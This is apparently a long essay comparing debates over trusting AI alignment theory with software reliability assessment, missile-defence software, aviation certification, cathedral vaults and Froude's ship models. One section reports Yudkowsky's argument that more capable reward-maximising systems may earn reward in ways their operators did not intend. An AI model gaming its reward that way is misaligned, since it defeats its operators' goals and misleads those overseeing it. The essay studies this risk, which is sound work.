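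The dialogue takes place in a world with aircraft and cannon but no calculus and no understanding of orbits. Beth, who works at an institute for the mathematics of rocketry, fears that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can aim at where the Moon will be and correct the course on the way, as pilots do. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working at great heights. The reader knows that they will, because fins work by deflecting air. But all of Alfonso's evidence about steering comes from conditions that the rocket will leave, and he has no reason to suspect this.

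Beth is studying a simpler problem. She wants to find the angle and speed at which an ideal cannonball would circle a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere and never land. She lacks the physics to solve it, but the solution is short. A ball fired horizontally near the ground falls about 4.9 metres in the first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres. A ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore falls no faster than the ground curves away beneath it, so it never lands. No cannon can fire a ball that fast, and a real ball would meet air. But someone who solves the problem learns that staying in orbit depends on sideways speed, which Alfonso would not learn from his proposal to study the Moon through a telescope.

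Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting the comfort of certainty. She answers that she is trying to get the chance of success above roughly zero, not to raise it from 99 percent to 100. A proof that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum ignores the wind, but engineers with such a proof might add steering jets and get there. She asks only for a sketch of how a simplified rocket would move, not a proof about the real one. The sketch must be definite enough that critics can look for a flaw and the designer cannot claim to have meant something else. Beth puts the chance of success near zero for an idea that merely sounds plausible, even if nobody has explained convincingly how it would fail. For one that seems thoroughly understood, she might go as high as 85 percent in the best conditions.

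This answers part of Shah's objection to proofs with false assumptions. Beth knows her assumptions are false and uses the results to understand the problem, much as Vincenti's group used Puckett's frictionless theory to find out why a wing had more drag than expected. The argument supports doing theoretical research, but not trusting a rocket because somebody has proved a theorem about it.

Beth's figure of nearly zero is reasonable for the Moon, which covers only about one part in 200,000 of the sky. A rocket that flew straight in a random direction would almost certainly miss it. Many engineering problems are more forgiving, as ship propeller design was. Yudkowsky's readers know that the Moon is hard to hit, but the dialogue gives them no independent reason to think that a safe AI is equally hard to find. One commenter complained that the argument worked for rockets but was much less convincing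 when applied to the specifics of AI.

Another commenter wrote an additional scene in which Alfonso points out that early aircraft crashed often and designers learned from the crashes. Beth replies that the first rocket to fly very high and miss the Moon will destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky's dialogue lacks this premise, so Alfonso's engineers could keep launching rockets and learn from where they went.

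*An extended rocket alignment analogy* moves the starting point back to 1400. People who wanted to reach the Moon then would have lacked chemistry, materials science and precision engineering as well as adequate mathematics, and they would have had no systematic way of developing them. Even if Beth is right that theory is indispensable, her colleagues might need better metals before they could use it. For AI, the post recommends work on both theory and engineering, because nobody knows which missing pieces matter most.

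### Predicting the result beforehand

In a separate essay, Yudkowsky criticised people who treat theory and observation as alternatives. When others proposed to test ideas about AI by writing programs, he asked to see the code before learning the result so that he could try to predict it. They resisted, and he came to suspect they thought he wanted to predict instead of experimenting.

He gave two reasons for making the predictions. The first was to practice. He argued that at some level of AI capability, an experiment could kill researchers if they fail to foresee its outcome, so they should find out how good their foresight is while mistakes are harmless. The second was to test the theory fairly. If its supporters don't say in advance what they expect, they can adjust their account afterwards, and critics can count an outcome against the theory even though the theory predicted it.

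In the essay, Yudkowsky uses the example of systems that learn by maximising a reward. He expected that making such a system smarter would often make it more helpful, up to some level of capability. Beyond that level, it would start finding ways to earn reward its operators had not foreseen and did not want. Researchers who accept this theory will not take good behaviour in weak systems as evidence about strong ones. However, a theory that predicts good results in every safe experiment and trouble later will be consistent with all the safe experiments whether or not it is true. To make it testable, its supporters have to derive another prediction that people can check early, such as small failures of the same kind.

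Yudkowsky agreed that it often works to set aside theories about the case at hand and ask how similar cases turned out. In a 2002 study by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week before the holiday, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before on average, so they would have predicted better by consulting earlier years. Earlier years are a good guide because this year's shopping has the same causes as last year's. For something new, however, people disagree about which past cases are similar, and Yudkowsky argued that they can settle this only by thinking about causes. As examples of successful causal modeling, he noted that engineers plotted the first Moon rocket's trajectory before launch and can verify computer chips before manufacturing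 them.

Both examples come from fields with well-tested theories, so they show what a good model can do rather than how often people manage to build one for something new. Yudkowsky conceded that most people are bad at giving up a theory when the evidence contradicts it, and that they might be safer with no big theories. The models he recommended could be rough and uncertain, and didn't have to be mathematical. Shah could accept nearly all of this, because he objected to safety guarantees, not to models.

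### What Kosoy would require

In 2026 Kosoy described the conditions under which she would rely on a theory to build a superintelligent AI. She was answering *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a post which argues that all approaches to alignment meet a common obstacle. The post expressed the hope that Kosoy and a colleague would not decide by themselves that they had solved the problem and then build a system on computational superimitation, an approach Kosoy favours. It said that very few people understand the approach's assumptions well enough to question them. This complicates Kosoy's claim that mathematics is legible to others, because even if any trained person can in principle check a mathematical argument, few people will be able to check one that few have learned to read.

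Speaking for herself and her research group CORAL, Kosoy replied that she did hope to build such a system on this approach or a later version of it, but only under four conditions. The theory would have to be far more developed than it is now. Its assumptions would need extensive theoretical support, which meant reducing them to a simple and intuitive core, working out their implications in detail to see whether they formed a coherent and convincing whole, and connecting them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. The theory would also need practical support from scaled-down models that researchers had built and studied with tools for examining their internal workings. Finally, waiting for stronger evidence would have to be infeasible because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to agree to a pause.

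Her list leaves a good deal to judgment. A theorem can show what follows from the assumptions, but people have to decide whether the core is intuitive and the whole picture convincing. This brings her closer to Shah, who said he would be largely satisfied by realistic assumptions that captured safety, even without a theorem.

Kosoy expects the tools for studying scaled-down models to come from the same theory as the design. If the theory leaves something out, the tools may leave it out too, and the small models will seem to confirm the theory. Researchers also need a reason to believe that a large system will behave like a small one, and if that reason comes from the theory too, the experiment does not test the theory independently. The theory's links with other sciences are a more useful check, because people established the results of those sciences for other purposes.

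The fourth condition, which concerns the alternatives to going ahead, could hold while the evidence for the theory was still weaker than Kosoy would like. She would then be comparing her own risky system with one she expected to be worse. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason to expect that time will be short. It argues that when people study how to align AI, others nearby can use their discoveries to make AI more capable, so alignment work keeps falling behind unless somebody achieves an extraordinary theoretical success. Kosoy said that she and CORAL welcomed thoughtful criticism but would not promise to wait for an academic consensus that she thought would never come. She also said they would vocally support a global moratorium on AI development that applied to them too.

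## The case that neither suffices without a record of use

Kosoy and Shah both hope to justify relying on a new system by reasoning about it beforehand, whether in mathematics or in words. But people who assess software for aircraft and trains have to promise failure rates too low to confirm by testing, and they can't easily make up the shortfall in evidence by reasoning. Some conclude that people can know a design is that reliable only after many copies have run for a long time with little change. If they are right, nobody could know that a radically new system was safe, even if it was.

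Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give examples of promises of extreme reliability. The usual requirement for an airliner's critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, although it formally excluded software faults. For one processor in urban trains, the limit was one failure in a trillion hours. Fleet size helps explain such strict limits. If a system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of suffering that failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

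### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵀ, which is 5 percent when *rT* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0. So testers who see no failure in 3/*r* hours can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *r*, meaning that if the rate were *r* or higher, the chance of seeing no failure would have been at most 1 in 20.

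| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testers can run several copies at once, but 1,000 copies would still need 340 years to reach the last line. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

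Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which gives the chance that the system will survive a further *t* hours. An assessor with a flat prior starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After *T* hours without a failure, her probability density for *r* is *T*e⁻ʳᵀ. At any given rate, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e⁻ʳᵗ, so she averages over all the rates:

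∫₀^∞ *T*e⁻ʳᵀ e⁻ʳᵗ d*r* = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the probability is one half. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe it running without failure for that long.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that a flat prior is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a program was written. They therefore asked what prior belief an assessor would need for 1,000 failure-free hours of testing to give her even odds of a million more. In one of their examples, she would already have to put the chance of a million failure-free hours at about 46 percent, so the test would raise it by only about four points.

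### Attempts to learn more from less testing

Programmers usually repair a program when it fails, and they could try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. They fitted a curve to these figures and extended it to the reliability that a flight-control system needs. By that estimate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

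Progress is slow because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. Programmers then wait longer for each remaining fault and gain less by removing it. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident that it had not except to run the repaired program for a long time.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of two failing together within an hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli calculated that it could be as high as about one in 100 if they don't. As with machine A in Shah's coin game, the error rate of each version does not determine how often the whole system fails.

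Engineers also can't find out whether two versions of a program fail independently by testing them for a reasonable time. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million, testers will probably see no joint failure in a century. They might conclude that the versions are independent and greatly overestimate the system's reliability. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone, so if one team gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to as well.

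Some systems avoid the limit because they act rarely and testers can simulate each occasion quickly. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives 1.32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. The testers must still choose realistic inputs and check that every answer is correct. They can't save time this way with a flight-control program, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

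### A missile defence without a rehearsal

The computer scientist David Parnas had applied similar reasoning to a system that might be used for real only once. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative needed software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, sat on a panel advising the programme until he resigned on 28 June 1985. Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that nobody could ever have much confidence in such software.

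His main reason was that nobody could test it realistically before a war, and a war would leave no time to correct it. He called programming "a trial and error craft" in which software becomes reliable through repairs in use. The Navy sent programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam the trucks that carried computers had debugging notes on their walls. Shah's success with new programming problems also depended partly on such repairs.

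Parnas didn't think that better methods would remove the need for experience. In 1977 two naval laboratories asked him to rewrite a real-time program using the methods that academics recommended, including formal specifications. They expected the project to take two to four years, and it was still unfinished when he resigned. He found that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and that engineers could apply them well only if they had built something similar before. A designer who divides a program into modules has to foresee which decisions will be difficult, and she will miss some if the problem is one that nobody has experience with, as managing a battle against thousands of missiles and decoys was.

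Parnas did not think mathematical proof would save the project either. The programs he had seen proved correct were all well under 500 lines long, though engineers have since proved longer ones. His other objections do not depend on program length. A proof needs a specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy one without knowing the enemy's weapons and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. The software would also have to work after an attacker had destroyed part of the equipment. In 20 years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he considered its assumptions extremely unrealistic.

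John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, argued in a letter that opponents of the defence had no basis in computer science for predicting its failure, and that engineers could simulate battles more complex and stressful than a real one (McCarthy 1985). He was right that an untestable system may work. But a simulated battle contains only decoys and tactics that somebody has thought of, so it does little to answer Parnas's point about what the designers don't know.

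The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, was more hopeful in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed that there could be no full-scale test short of war, that the software would contain errors, and that proofs about programs would not be enough on their own. But it thought the problem was the designs contractors had proposed, which required the whole system to coordinate closely. If small groups of satellites acted mostly on their own information, engineers could test a few groups and infer how the full system would perform. In some cases tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent, so designers could give much of it up.

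The panel compared this with American offensive missiles, which nobody had tested all together either. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 percent of those missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

This is a good reply to the fear that errors will spread from one part to another, but a weaker reply to the threat of enemy countermeasures. If a new decoy fools one group of satellites, it will probably fool every group that runs the same software, and tests with known decoys will not reveal the weakness. The panel itself said that planners could trust the offensive forces partly because they were diverse, so that a countermeasure to one weapon would leave the others effective. Loosening the coordination between identical groups does not make them diverse.

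The panel also set a lower standard for the system than Parnas did. It expected early versions to stop enough missiles to make an attacker unsure of success, not nearly all of them. A defence of uncertain quality might meet that standard, but it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete.

### Airliners and reactors

Civil aviation regulators approve new airliners before they have any service record, but the regulators do not claim to have measured the software's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the industry's own guidelines, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not support one with enough confidence. The guidelines asked for good practice and documentation instead. The Airbus A320 depended on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation*, a paper on avionics, reports that an official of the British authority that certified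 the A320 admitted to limits on how fully the authority could verify the aircraft's software.

Airliners are nevertheless extremely reliable. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argues that tests and models could not have produced such reliability by themselves, because even rigorous assessments can contain errors that nobody can detect. He attributes the reliability to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous amount of flying. Airlines report faults, investigators find the causes, and engineers correct the faults in existing aircraft and the next model. Because the next model is much like the last, most of what they learned still applies.

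In 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost a large part of its upper fuselage in flight. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, uses this case to introduce what he calls epistemic accidents, which happen because engineers relied on a false belief they had good reason to hold. He disputes the usual assumption that somebody must have made a mistake and could in principle have foreseen the failure. If he is right, more careful engineers will not prevent every such accident, though they can learn from each one.

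The size of the record matters as much as the learning. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. If a critical system never failed in that time, the 3/*r* rule would put its failure rate below about one in 33 million hours. Confirming a rate of one in a billion hours would take about 30 such fleets. To support that figure, engineers have to pool the records of different models and decide that the models are alike in the ways that matter.

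A service record does not show how much of it still applies after a system changes, so someone needs judgment or theory to decide. In conventional engineering, designers can sometimes show by analysis that a small change does not affect the rest of a machine. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another part that cannot bear it. They knew of no measure of similarity for software, and doubted that anyone could say how far experience with automatic landing carries over to a program that flies the whole aircraft.

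Departures from the design matter too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 in flight, and investigators found that the bolts meant to secure it were missing. Years of safe flying by properly bolted aircraft were no evidence that this one was safe. Downer notes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that any failure in a modern jetliner is unusual.

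Nuclear reactors, unlike jetliners, are too few and too varied for their service records to test the very low accident rates that their designers calculate. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, therefore objects to the argument that engineers can prove reactors safe to the same standard because they have done so for jetliners. If a designer claims less than one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years, confirming the claim with 95 percent confidence would take 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 750 years for 400 identical reactors. The designer may be right, but operators will depend on her calculation for the reactor's whole life without finding out.

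Even a long record of reliability can end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini's example of complex software with a superb history was the Bell telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. They noted that this was before a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### How much prior knowledge can save

An assessor who has good reasons for confidence before testing begins does not need the full billion hours. Statisticians have a way of giving her credit for those reasons without asking for a complete prior, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. In its simplest form, she states only her confidence *P* that the system has no fault that could ever make it fail. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate *r*. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance that it fails in the next hour is approximately

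(1 − *P*)*r*e⁻ʳᵀ / [*P* + (1 − *P*)e⁻ʳᵀ]

She then assumes whatever *r* makes this chance largest. It turns out to be slightly more than 1/*T*. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed during the test, and one with a much lower rate will probably survive the next hour. Spreading her doubt over several rates can't make the result any worse. For a one in a billion chance of failure in the next hour, she needs the following tests:

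| Confidence beforehand that there are no faults | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million | 32,000 years |
| 90% | 39 million | 4,500 years |
| 99% | 3.7 million | 420 years |
| 99.9% | 370,000 | 42 years |
| 99.99% | 37,000 | 4.2 years |

With a flat prior, an assessor would need a billion hours of testing, or 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed, which weakens any claim that only an enormous service record is enough. But the test becomes practical only if she starts out almost certain of the system's reliability.

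Test hours would be stronger evidence if she could rule out rare faults. Someone who believed that a program was either perfect or bad enough to fail every 100 hours would be nearly convinced it was perfect after 1,000 hours without a failure. Real programs give little support for that belief. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault would still cause errors more than 20 times as often as the aircraft requirement allows, and a 37,000-hour test would have less than one chance in a thousand of revealing it.

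An assessor might base her confidence on the people who built the system. If she starts with no knowledge of their success rate and they have succeeded in all *n* of their previous projects, the chance that they succeed in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give a 92 percent chance, and reaching 99.99 percent takes almost 10,000 successes. A project counts as a success here only if the product was ultra-reliable, which nobody can confirm without long service. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones. Experienced builders may well deserve more trust than this formula gives them, but she would need evidence for that.

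A proof could justify more confidence, but *P* has to cover everything that might make the real system fail. Littlewood and Strigini thought better techniques could greatly reduce errors in proofs. Their more basic worry, close to Shah's, was that a proof's assumptions may not match the real product and its surroundings. An assessor who is certain of the proof but only 99 percent sure of its assumptions must still use the 99 percent line of the table. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said no such problems existed in 1993. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation.

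For more modest targets, prior knowledge makes a practical difference. British nuclear power guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to act). With a flat prior, assessors would need about 10,000 successful trials to reach that figure. If a proof and other evidence justified 90 percent confidence that the software had no faults, they would need about 400. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

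Engineers who accept such a limit add separate safety mechanisms, so that no single program has to be ultra-reliable. If two mechanisms each fail once in 10,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Engineers have better reason to expect independent failures from a program and a simple mechanical device than from two programs written to the same specification, but they still have to look for a common cause, such as a fire or a loss of power, that could disable both.

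## Why builders' rules of thumb carry over to some structures and not others

Cathedral builders did not have many buildings of any one design to learn from. Each of the largest churches was a one-off that took decades to finish, and a builder who wanted a larger one had only smaller ones to go by. He also had no theory of structures, which engineers first applied in the nineteenth century, according to *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006). Yet many of the largest vaults have stood for centuries.

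The builders relied on ratios. In a late Gothic manual that Huerta describes, the builder makes the wall thickness a tenth of the choir's span and the buttress depth three tenths. Renaissance vaults were heavier, and their builders made the buttress depth between a third and a half of the span. Heyman explains in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up* that builders found such proportions by trial and error over some 2,000 years.

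A ratio of this kind is a *similarity rule*, a rule about which quantities a designer must match for a small model or older design to predict a larger or newer one. The masons matched only proportions, using the same fractions for large spans as for small ones. This is safe only if the cause of collapse does not depend on a building's size.

### How masonry fails

A structure must be strong enough not to break, stiff enough not to bend too far, and stable enough not to topple or fold up. In the introductory chapter of the new edition of his book *The Stone Skeleton*, Heyman (2025) argues that usually only stability is critical for masonry.

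The stone in a cathedral is stressed far below its crushing strength. In a plain stone column, the stress at the base is the column's weight divided by its cross-section, which equals its height times the weight of a cubic metre of stone, whatever its width. A medium sandstone might weigh 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre and crush at 40,000 kilonewtons per square metre (40 megapascals), so a column of it would crush under its own weight at a height of 40,000 ÷ 20 = 2,000 metres. Huerta uses a sandstone half as strong, which would still reach a kilometre. The tallest Gothic vaults, at Beauvais in northern France, are 48 metres high. Cathedral piers also carry vaults, roofs and the force of the wind, but Heyman estimates that even those under a tower are stressed to less than a tenth of the stone's crushing strength, and flying buttresses to about a hundredth.

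An arch usually fails by losing its shape. Its wedge-shaped stones press on one another, and the path of that force through the arch is called the line of thrust. This line is shaped like a hanging chain turned upside down. Masonry can resist pushing but hardly any pulling, so the line has to stay inside the stone. If it reaches the edge in enough places, the joints open like hinges and the arch folds. A semicircular arch thinner than about one eighteenth of its span cannot contain the line, and masons typically made their arches two or three times that thick.

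Doubling every dimension of a stone arch makes each stone eight times as heavy. The forces keep the same directions and relative sizes, so the line of thrust passes through the corresponding points of the larger arch. A vault that pushes with a force *H* at height *h* tends to tip its buttress over with a moment *Hh*, while a buttress of weight *W* and depth *d* resists with a moment *Wd*/2. In a building twice the size, both moments are 16 times as large, so their ratio is unchanged.

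Heyman showed in 1966 that a theorem developed for steel frames also applies to masonry, assuming that the stone never crushes, cannot resist tension and does not slide. According to this "safe theorem", a structure will not collapse under given loads if at least one pattern of internal forces balances those loads and stays within the stone. Masons built without the theorem for centuries, but it explains why their ratios worked, and its assumptions show where problems could arise.

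### Galileo's limit

Galileo had reached the opposite conclusion about proportional rules in his *Two New Sciences* of 1638. Fowler (2006), in *Scaling*, describes its opening example. Of two ships with identical proportions and materials, the larger needs proportionately more support at its launch, or it may break under its own weight. The reason is that weight grows with volume, whereas the strength of a part grows with its cross-section:

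| Quantity | Every length doubled | Every length multiplied by *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 times | *k*³ |
| Cross-section | 4 times | *k*² |
| Stress due to weight | 2 times | *k* |
| Moment tipping a buttress over | 16 times | *k*⁴ |
| Moment holding it upright | 16 times | *k*⁴ |

If a structure works at a third of its breaking stress, a copy more than three times as large will break. Proportional rules therefore fail wherever strength governs the design, as it does in some parts of masonry structures. A stone lintel, a beam laid across an opening, has to resist tension along its underside. When it carries only its own weight, the greatest tension is three quarters of the stone's weight per cubic metre times the square of the span, divided by the depth. If sandstone can resist a tension of 2 megapascals, a lintel ten times as long as it is deep will break at a span of about 13 metres,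 even though shorter lintels with the same proportions hold.

Galileo thought his law also ruled out "ships, palaces, or temples of enormous size". Huerta argues that Galileo was wrong about the buildings. Stress in a masonry arch doubles when its size doubles, but it starts so low that stability remains the more demanding requirement. Assuming a cautious working stress of 4 megapascals, Huerta calculates that strength becomes the limit for an arch of twice the minimum thickness only at a span of about 128 metres. The longest medieval example he gives, a bridge at Trezzo in Italy, spanned 72 metres.

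For smaller arches, a designer who considered only stress would do worse than a mason using his ratio. An arch spanning 18 metres must be at least a metre thick to contain the line of thrust. Huerta finds that keeping the stress within 4 megapascals requires only 80 millimetres more than that minimum, which leaves the arch close to collapse, whereas the mason would have made it twice the minimum. Galileo's law was correct, but he extrapolated it from beams to buildings without checking that buildings fail in the same way.

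### The dome of Florence

The dome of Florence Cathedral, built under Filippo Brunelleschi between about 1417 and 1436, spans about 42 metres. The ancient Pantheon in Rome is slightly wider, at 43 metres, but the method of building the Florence dome was new. Builders normally erected a dome over a temporary timber framework that held it up until it was complete, and Brunelleschi proposed to build his without one.

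A dome can stand unfinished because each closed ring of bricks acts like an arch lying on its side, and its bricks cannot fall inwards without squeezing their neighbours. Until the ring is closed, bricks can slide off the sloping course below. Bartoli, Betti and colleagues (2016), in *Synergistic and Interdisciplinary Approaches for the Conservation of Monumental Heritage*, describe how Brunelleschi interrupted the flat bricks about every 1.2 metres with upright ones, which held them in place and formed a herringbone pattern. According to Princeton Engineering (2020), a computer analysis confirmed that the technique works. Brunelleschi left no drawings or construction notes to show how he arrived at it. Builders in Iran had used the pattern in a mosque at Ardestan around 1088, so he may have adapted an existing practice.

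Brunelleschi also asked his employers to trust only part of the design in advance. Your Way to Florence's *The Cupola of Brunelleschi*, a guide for visitors, reports that he first vaulted a small chapel to demonstrate the technique. In his plan for the cathedral, which National Geographic quotes, he committed to building only the first 57 feet without ordinary scaffolding. After that, the builders would decide how to continue based on how the work had gone, because "only practical experience will teach that which is to be followed". The dome rose by about 2.5 metres a year, so they could watch each ring before adding many more. They could stop or change their approach, although a collapse would still have been a catastrophe.

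Brunelleschi put belts of stone and timber around the dome to stop it spreading, but they did not prevent it from cracking. Bartoli and colleagues report that the largest cracks are now 5 to 6 centimetres wide and run through both shells. In 1695 Galileo's pupil Vincenzo Viviani blamed the outward push of the dome's own weight. Others have blamed sinking foundations or changes in temperature. In 1985 a government committee reported on the first numerical model of the whole dome and again blamed its weight, along with masonry's inability to resist tension.

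According to Heyman, a dome with cracks like these can still be safe. When a dome splits from top to bottom, opposite segments lean against each other like the two halves of an arch, and they stand as long as the line of thrust stays within them. Viviani and his colleagues wanted to add iron ties, but the public opposed it, and the dome still has no steel chains. Its shape has evidently made up for belts that did not fully work, though nobody knows whether Brunelleschi had counted on that.

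### The vaults of Beauvais

Masons completed the choir of Beauvais Cathedral in 1272, with vaults about a seventh higher than the 42-metre vaults at Amiens. In November 1284 several flying buttresses broke and part of the vaulting fell.

Size alone is a poor explanation for the collapse at Beauvais. Enlarging Amiens by a seventh in every direction would raise its stresses by a seventh. Huerta lists an average stress of only 1.3 megapascals in the main piers at Beauvais, less than in St Peter's in Rome. The enlarged building would even resist a wind of given speed slightly better. Enlarging a building by a factor *k* multiplies the wind's tipping moment by *k*³, because wind pressure acts on an area, but multiplies the moment from the building's weight by *k*⁴. Either the builders changed the proportions, or the collapse depended on something the proportions did not control.

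Vernhes, Renault and Zotna (2024), in *Cathédrale de Beauvais*, argue that the builders decided during the work to raise the vaults by several metres, after sizing the parts below for a lower building. The vaults then pushed outwards at a greater height against supports that were no deeper. Small permanent movements followed, and after some years the stones of the ribs no longer pressed firmly enough on one another. As evidence, Vernhes and colleagues cite the repairs, which stiffened the upper parts throughout. This shows what the repairers thought was wrong, though they could have been mistaken.

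Another explanation is that the mortar slowly gave way. The nineteenth-century architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, and later Heyman, suggested that the mortar between the courses settled while the slender single-stone shafts did not, until the shafts broke and the flying buttresses collapsed with them. In *The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284*, Como (2009) examines whether gradually yielding mortar could have made the tall piers buckle, meaning bend sideways under load. This kind of instability does depend on size, because piers of the same proportions and stiffness buckle at the same stress, but the stress due to their weight rises with size. Yielding mortar makes a pier less stiff, so it can buckle years after construction.

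Heyman had calculated that the structure was stable, and since it had stood for 12 years, he suggested that the ground beneath it had been slowly compressing. Vernhes and colleagues reply that water drains too easily from the gravelly soil and chalk at Beauvais for the compression to have taken that long. The repairers also made the building heavier without strengthening its foundations. Quintas (1995), in *A Study Of Structural Behaviour Of Beauvais Cathedral*, questioned Heyman's calculation by working out a pattern of forces in which the arches across the choir could not support the vault. But under the safe theorem, one unsatisfactory pattern does not show that a building will fall, as long as another pattern is satisfactory. Neither calculation shows how changes in the mortar over a decade would affect the structure.

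Wind is the remaining possible cause. A storm probably triggered the collapse, according to Beauvais Cathedral's own history, and some engineers have proposed that gusts made the buttresses sway.

If Vernhes and colleagues are right, the collapse is evidence for the old ratios, because the builders had departed from them. If the piers buckled instead, the ratios left out something that grows with size and time, and following them would not have protected an even taller church. Specialists still disagree about the cause after more than seven centuries, so the builders of 1284 could hardly have learned from the collapse how high they could safely build.

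### Froude's ship models

The same problem arises whenever several forces grow at different rates with size. Peterson (2002) notes that Galileo used this idea to explain why the smaller of two similar objects falls a little more slowly through air. It has more surface for its weight, so drag slows it more. The resistance a ship meets from making waves also scales differently from the friction of water against its hull.

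Naval engineers had long towed models, but they could not apply the results accurately to full-size vessels until William Froude worked out how in the 1870s, according to Scientific American Supplement's *Experimental Aid In The Design Of High Speed Steamships*. The waves that travel with a ship have a length proportional to the square of its speed. A model makes the same wave pattern in miniature only if the square of its speed shrinks in proportion to its length, so Froude set the towing speed to match. He would tow a 12-foot model of a 300-foot ship, which is 25 times shorter, at a fifth of the ship's speed, then multiply the model's wave-making resistance by 25³, or 15,625, to get the ship's.

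Froude could not match friction at the same time. Engineers later established that friction scales correctly in the same liquid only if speed times length stays constant, which would mean towing the model at 25 times the ship's speed. Froude measured friction separately instead. His *Report to the Lords Commissioners of the Admiralty on Experiments* describes how he towed thin planks up to 50 feet long, coated with varnish, tinfoil, calico or sand. At 600 feet a minute, a varnished plank 2 feet long met an average resistance of 0.41 pounds per square foot, and a 50-foot plank met 0.25. The front of a long plank drags water along with it, so the rear rubs against water that is already moving.

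With such figures, engineers could calculate the model's friction, subtract it from its total resistance, scale up the remainder, and add the friction calculated for the ship. If the 300-foot ship travels at 20 feet a second and its hull creates friction like a varnished surface, multiplying the model's friction by 15,625 would overstate the ship's friction by about 70 to 80 percent.

Froude still had to extrapolate from 50-foot planks to 300-foot ships. He admitted that the law behind the decrease in friction "has yet to be discovered", so he set upper and lower limits. If friction per square foot stopped falling beyond 50 feet, his figures would give a total of about 69 pounds for a varnished strip 300 feet long and one foot wide, at 600 feet a minute. If it kept falling with length as it had between 20 and 50 feet, the total would be about 65 pounds. He argued that the true value had to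 lie between these limits and that the difference between them hardly mattered in practice.

Trials supported the method. RINA's *William Froude the father of hydrodynamics* says that Froude used models of 3, 6 and 12 feet, which let him compare different sizes before relying on the rule for a ship. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* reports that his results also agreed with the resistance of the *Greyhound*, a full-size naval ship, when it was towed.

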